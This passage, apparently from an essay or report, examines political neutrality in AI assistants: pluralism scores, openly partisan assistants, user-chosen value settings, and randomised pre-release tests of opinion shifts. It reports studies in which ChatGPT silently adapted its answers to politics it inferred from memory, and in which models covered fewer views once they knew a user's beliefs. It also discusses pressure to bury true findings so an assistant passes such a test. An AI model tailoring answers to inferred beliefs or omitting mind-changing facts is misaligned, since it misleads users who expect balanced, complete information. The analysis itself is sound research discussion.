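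Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with the public's ratings of political slant. Models that represented more views tended to be rated as more slanted, but with only seven models and a moderate correlation (−0.41), this could easily be chance. Still, an assistant could plausibly look neutral by giving a bland answer that few people recognise as their own view.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings, and from these they estimated scores on the political questions for three newer models. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all. These estimates are rougher than scores from human ratings. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the method predicted 0.33, while the actual ratings gave 0.23.

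A high score isn't enough for a good answer either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also measuring validity, the share of views in the answer that people hold or consider defensible. An assistant that listed all five views on the minimum wage, plus 15 that nobody holds, would represent everyone but have a validity of only 5/20, or 0.25. The result also depends on whom the researchers ask. A group of restaurant owners might not include anyone who thinks the minimum wage should be $20.

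Neither measure shows whether an answer changes opinions, and approval ratings don't either. An answer that represents more views will probably include more arguments a voter hasn't heard, so it could easily shift her opinion more than a narrower answer would.

### Assistants that take sides openly

A company could stop trying to be neutral and announce its assistant's politics. A trade union might offer an assistant that argues for a $15 minimum wage, and an association of small businesses might offer one that argues for $12. Users would know which side each assistant took, and neither organisation would have to decide where the political centre lies or promise neutrality it couldn't deliver. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, and want only that some widely trusted neutral models exist as well.

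But an assistant's announced leaning isn't always accurate, as the Washington Post's results for Gab's supposedly conservative Arya showed, so somebody would have to test openly partisan assistants too.

The main objection is that people would sort themselves into political camps. An opinion piece in City Journal warns that users who choose assistants that share their beliefs could make echo chambers and polarisation worse. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe how this could happen even if no company intended it. If Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants, and each company trains its assistant on its own users' feedback, the assistants could drift apart, which would give people more reason to choose by party.

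There is evidence that people choose assistants partly based on politics. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated ratings, one model with ratings from a 90% Democratic audience and the other with ratings from a 90% Republican one. Afterwards, the two models in each pair gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions, depending on the model family. In every run, the differences on average matched the politics of the audiences. With gentler training, which they tested in two model families, the share of questions answered differently fell to between 3% and 4%.

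Törnberg and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme split and don't claim that real audiences are so divided. They used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and some of the differences could come from chance variation in training. They also simulated the full cycle rather than observing it in real users, so nobody yet knows whether users would notice the differences and switch.

They also found a possible remedy in a smaller test. Replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced the share of questions with different answers from 32% to 4%. A company that runs several assistants could do this fairly easily. Rival companies would have to share data, and an openly partisan company might not want to, because it sells a distinctive outlook.

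Talking to a partisan assistant doesn't have to harden anyone's views. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the researchers' instructions to a chatbot that disagreed with a participant said that people overestimate how much their own party agrees with them and underestimate how much the other party does. An assistant that openly supported the Republicans could similarly surprise a Democrat by arguing for a $15 minimum wage. But the researchers designed their chatbot to surprise people, and a company whose customers want agreement has little reason to do the same.

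Sorting is therefore a serious risk, but its size depends on how many people want a partisan assistant. In a study by Stray and colleagues, participants liked balanced answers nearly as much as answers from their own side, which gives some reason to think most people don't need a partisan assistant.

### Letting users set the values

One assistant could serve people with different values if each user chose the values it applied. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls a model's ability to faithfully reflect a chosen perspective steerable pluralism. A voter might tell the assistant that she cares most about the poorest workers, or that she distrusts government rules, and it would weigh the arguments about the minimum wage accordingly. The developer would have no political aim in offering these choices, as long as it served every choice equally well.

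This differs from an assistant that guesses what the user believes. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions, through its memory and custom instructions, and then asked it about unrelated topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it had inferred. A user who mentions that she hunts may not want that to affect what the assistant tells her about wages, and she may not notice if it does. If she chooses a political perspective in a setting instead, she can see that choice and undo it.

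The best objection is that users will choose values that confirm what they already think. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once a user's belief was known. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that identified each user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while a smaller model's answers hardly changed.

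The objection is more convincing for some settings than for others. If the user's setting is "I support raising the minimum wage", an obliging assistant will find her more reasons to support it. If it is "I care most about the poorest workers", the assistant could tell her that raising the minimum wage would increase many workers' pay, but that some of them might lose their jobs. She could easily end up less sure of her view. Developers could therefore offer settings for values and priorities but not for conclusions.

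They could also let a setting change the order and weight of considerations, but not which facts or main objections appear. A tester could check this by comparing the views covered with and without the setting. If the case against a raise disappeared when the voter said she cared about poor workers, the setting would be changing more than it should.

Even with good settings, the developer still has to choose a default response, because many users will never open the menu. The list of available values also influences people. A menu that offered "fairness", "freedom" and "growth" but not "tradition" or "duty" would make some outlooks easier to choose than others.

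### Testing for opinion shifts before release

A developer could keep a single assistant for everyone, test whether each new version shifts users' opinions, and publish in advance how large a shift it will accept. No company, government or researcher seems to have proposed exactly this. Dai and Xiao suggest setting tolerances for conflicting tests of neutrality, but not this kind of trial. The Department of Energy's contract clause requires contractors to test answers, not users' opinions. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework tracked persuasion as a risk, but that category covered how persuasive a model could be, not whether its ordinary answers shifted opinions. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025.

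Such a test would be expensive but possible. On the minimum wage, the developer would run a randomised trial that compares support for a $15 wage among people who used the new version and people who used a baseline, such as a web search. Assume that opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With n people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about

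1.96 × 30 × √(2/n)

This equals one point when n is about 6,900. If the developer also asks for people's opinions beforehand, and the answers before and after correlate at 0.9, about 1,300 people per group are enough.

The developer might publish a tolerance of two points. The measured shift would then have to be less than one point in either direction for the developer to be reasonably sure that the true shift is within the tolerance. Testing 20 issues this way would take about 52,000 people, which is fewer than took part in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments. It would take about 13,000 if each person answered questions on four issues. An assistant with no effect would still fail on about one issue in 20 by chance, so the developer should repeat a failed test before changing the assistant.

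The most serious objection is that the test would reward developers for leaving out true information that changes people's minds. Suppose a careful new study finds that states that raised their minimum wage to $15 lost very few jobs. An assistant that reports it moves voters four points towards supporting a $15 minimum wage and fails the test. The developer could pass by having the assistant mention the study in the last line, or not at all. Training an assistant to have no influence would make this problem worse, because the test tolerates some shift and developers don't train the model directly on the result. But a developer with a release date to meet would still feel pressure to play down or omit such findings.

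One way to reduce that pressure is to require the developer to explain a failed test, rather than block the release. The developer would publish the size of the shift, the answers that produced it and its best account of the cause. If the cause was the new study, the developer could release the assistant unchanged. The published details would also give journalists and researchers something specific to check.

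The developer could also apply the tolerance only to differences in presentation, such as the order of arguments in the answer about rent caps. Every version compared would then report the study, so the developer would have no reason to hide it. This wouldn't measure the assistant's whole effect, and someone would still have to decide which facts every version must include.

A developer could easily manipulate a tolerance if it chose the issues itself, for example by testing the model on the minimum wage and skipping immigration. An outside body could instead choose the issues shortly before each trial, after the developer had finished the model.
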